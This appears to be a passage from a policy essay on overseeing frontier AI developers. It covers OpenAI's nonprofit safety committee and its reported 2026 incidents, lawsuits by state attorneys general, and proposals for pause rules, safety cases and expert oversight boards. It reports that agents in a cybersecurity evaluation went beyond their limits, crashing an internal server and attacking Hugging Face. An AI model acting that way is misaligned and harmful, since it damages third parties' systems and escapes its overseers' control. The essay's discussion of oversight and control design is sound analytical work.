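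The agent incidents of 2026 were a harder test. On June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, before the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. It found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, so the work fell to part-time directors.

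The terms also only partly fit these events. They cover safety practices in "model development and deployment", so testing was within the committee's remit. But the only halt they mention is to releases, and nobody was about to release these agents. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

In September, OpenAI met its deadline to add another nonprofit-only director about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, notes that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. Christiano may strengthen the committee's work if he serves on it, but those nine can still outvote him and the other nonprofit-only director.

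The attorneys general mainly used other powers to respond to the attack. Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, IAPP, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware sent its own subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On November 16 California sued the nonprofit and the company, accusing them of misleading the public about their safeguards and endangering it with unsafe tests.

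California sued under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not under the memorandum. This may be because the memorandum sends disputes to a San Francisco court but sets no fines for a breach, while the suit seeks civil penalties and an order to end the danger. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also describes the accusation that OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigators. The court has not ruled on the accusations.

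Bonta could still reopen the agreement. A coalition has asked him to review whether the nonprofit's structure protects it from conflicts of interest before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project. Other states could not easily impose similar terms on other developers. Jennings and Bonta had leverage because OpenAI was a charity that needed them not to object, and neither Google nor Anthropic began as a charity.

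### Designing safer intervention

A government can reduce the harm its own powers might do. Oversight should begin when a developer trains a model or starts using it internally, so that developers cannot avoid it by keeping the model in the laboratory. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could tell agencies about their internal systems in exchange for energy supplies and better security. Penalties should also be lighter for companies that report faults promptly and heavier for those that hide them.

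Officials who can stop a model should publish their criteria, give reasons and face quick court review. They should not work for the agency that buys the models or promotes the industry, a conflict of interest that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's credibility. Congress could also require the government to keep several suppliers and forbid it from excluding a company for publicly criticizing the government.

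Hastings-Woodhouse designed her pause rules for a state project, but they would also suit a private company under supervision. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, so that a saboteur could not delay the work for long. To resume, the team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. A supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to approve each major step: the start of training, the work that follows it, internal use, and any new access for the model.

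She wants Congress to give this board its authority, which would make the board harder for a president to ignore. She also concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so the rules would probably lead to real pauses. For urgent warnings, she cites as a model a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

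If a government still chose a single project, Forethought suggests limiting it to the initial training and safety testing of models. The project would have to share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. If several developers remained, a central body could decide whether any of them may train a significantly more capable model. Either arrangement would leave some power outside the central body, and both would need a statute to keep the next administration from changing the terms at will.
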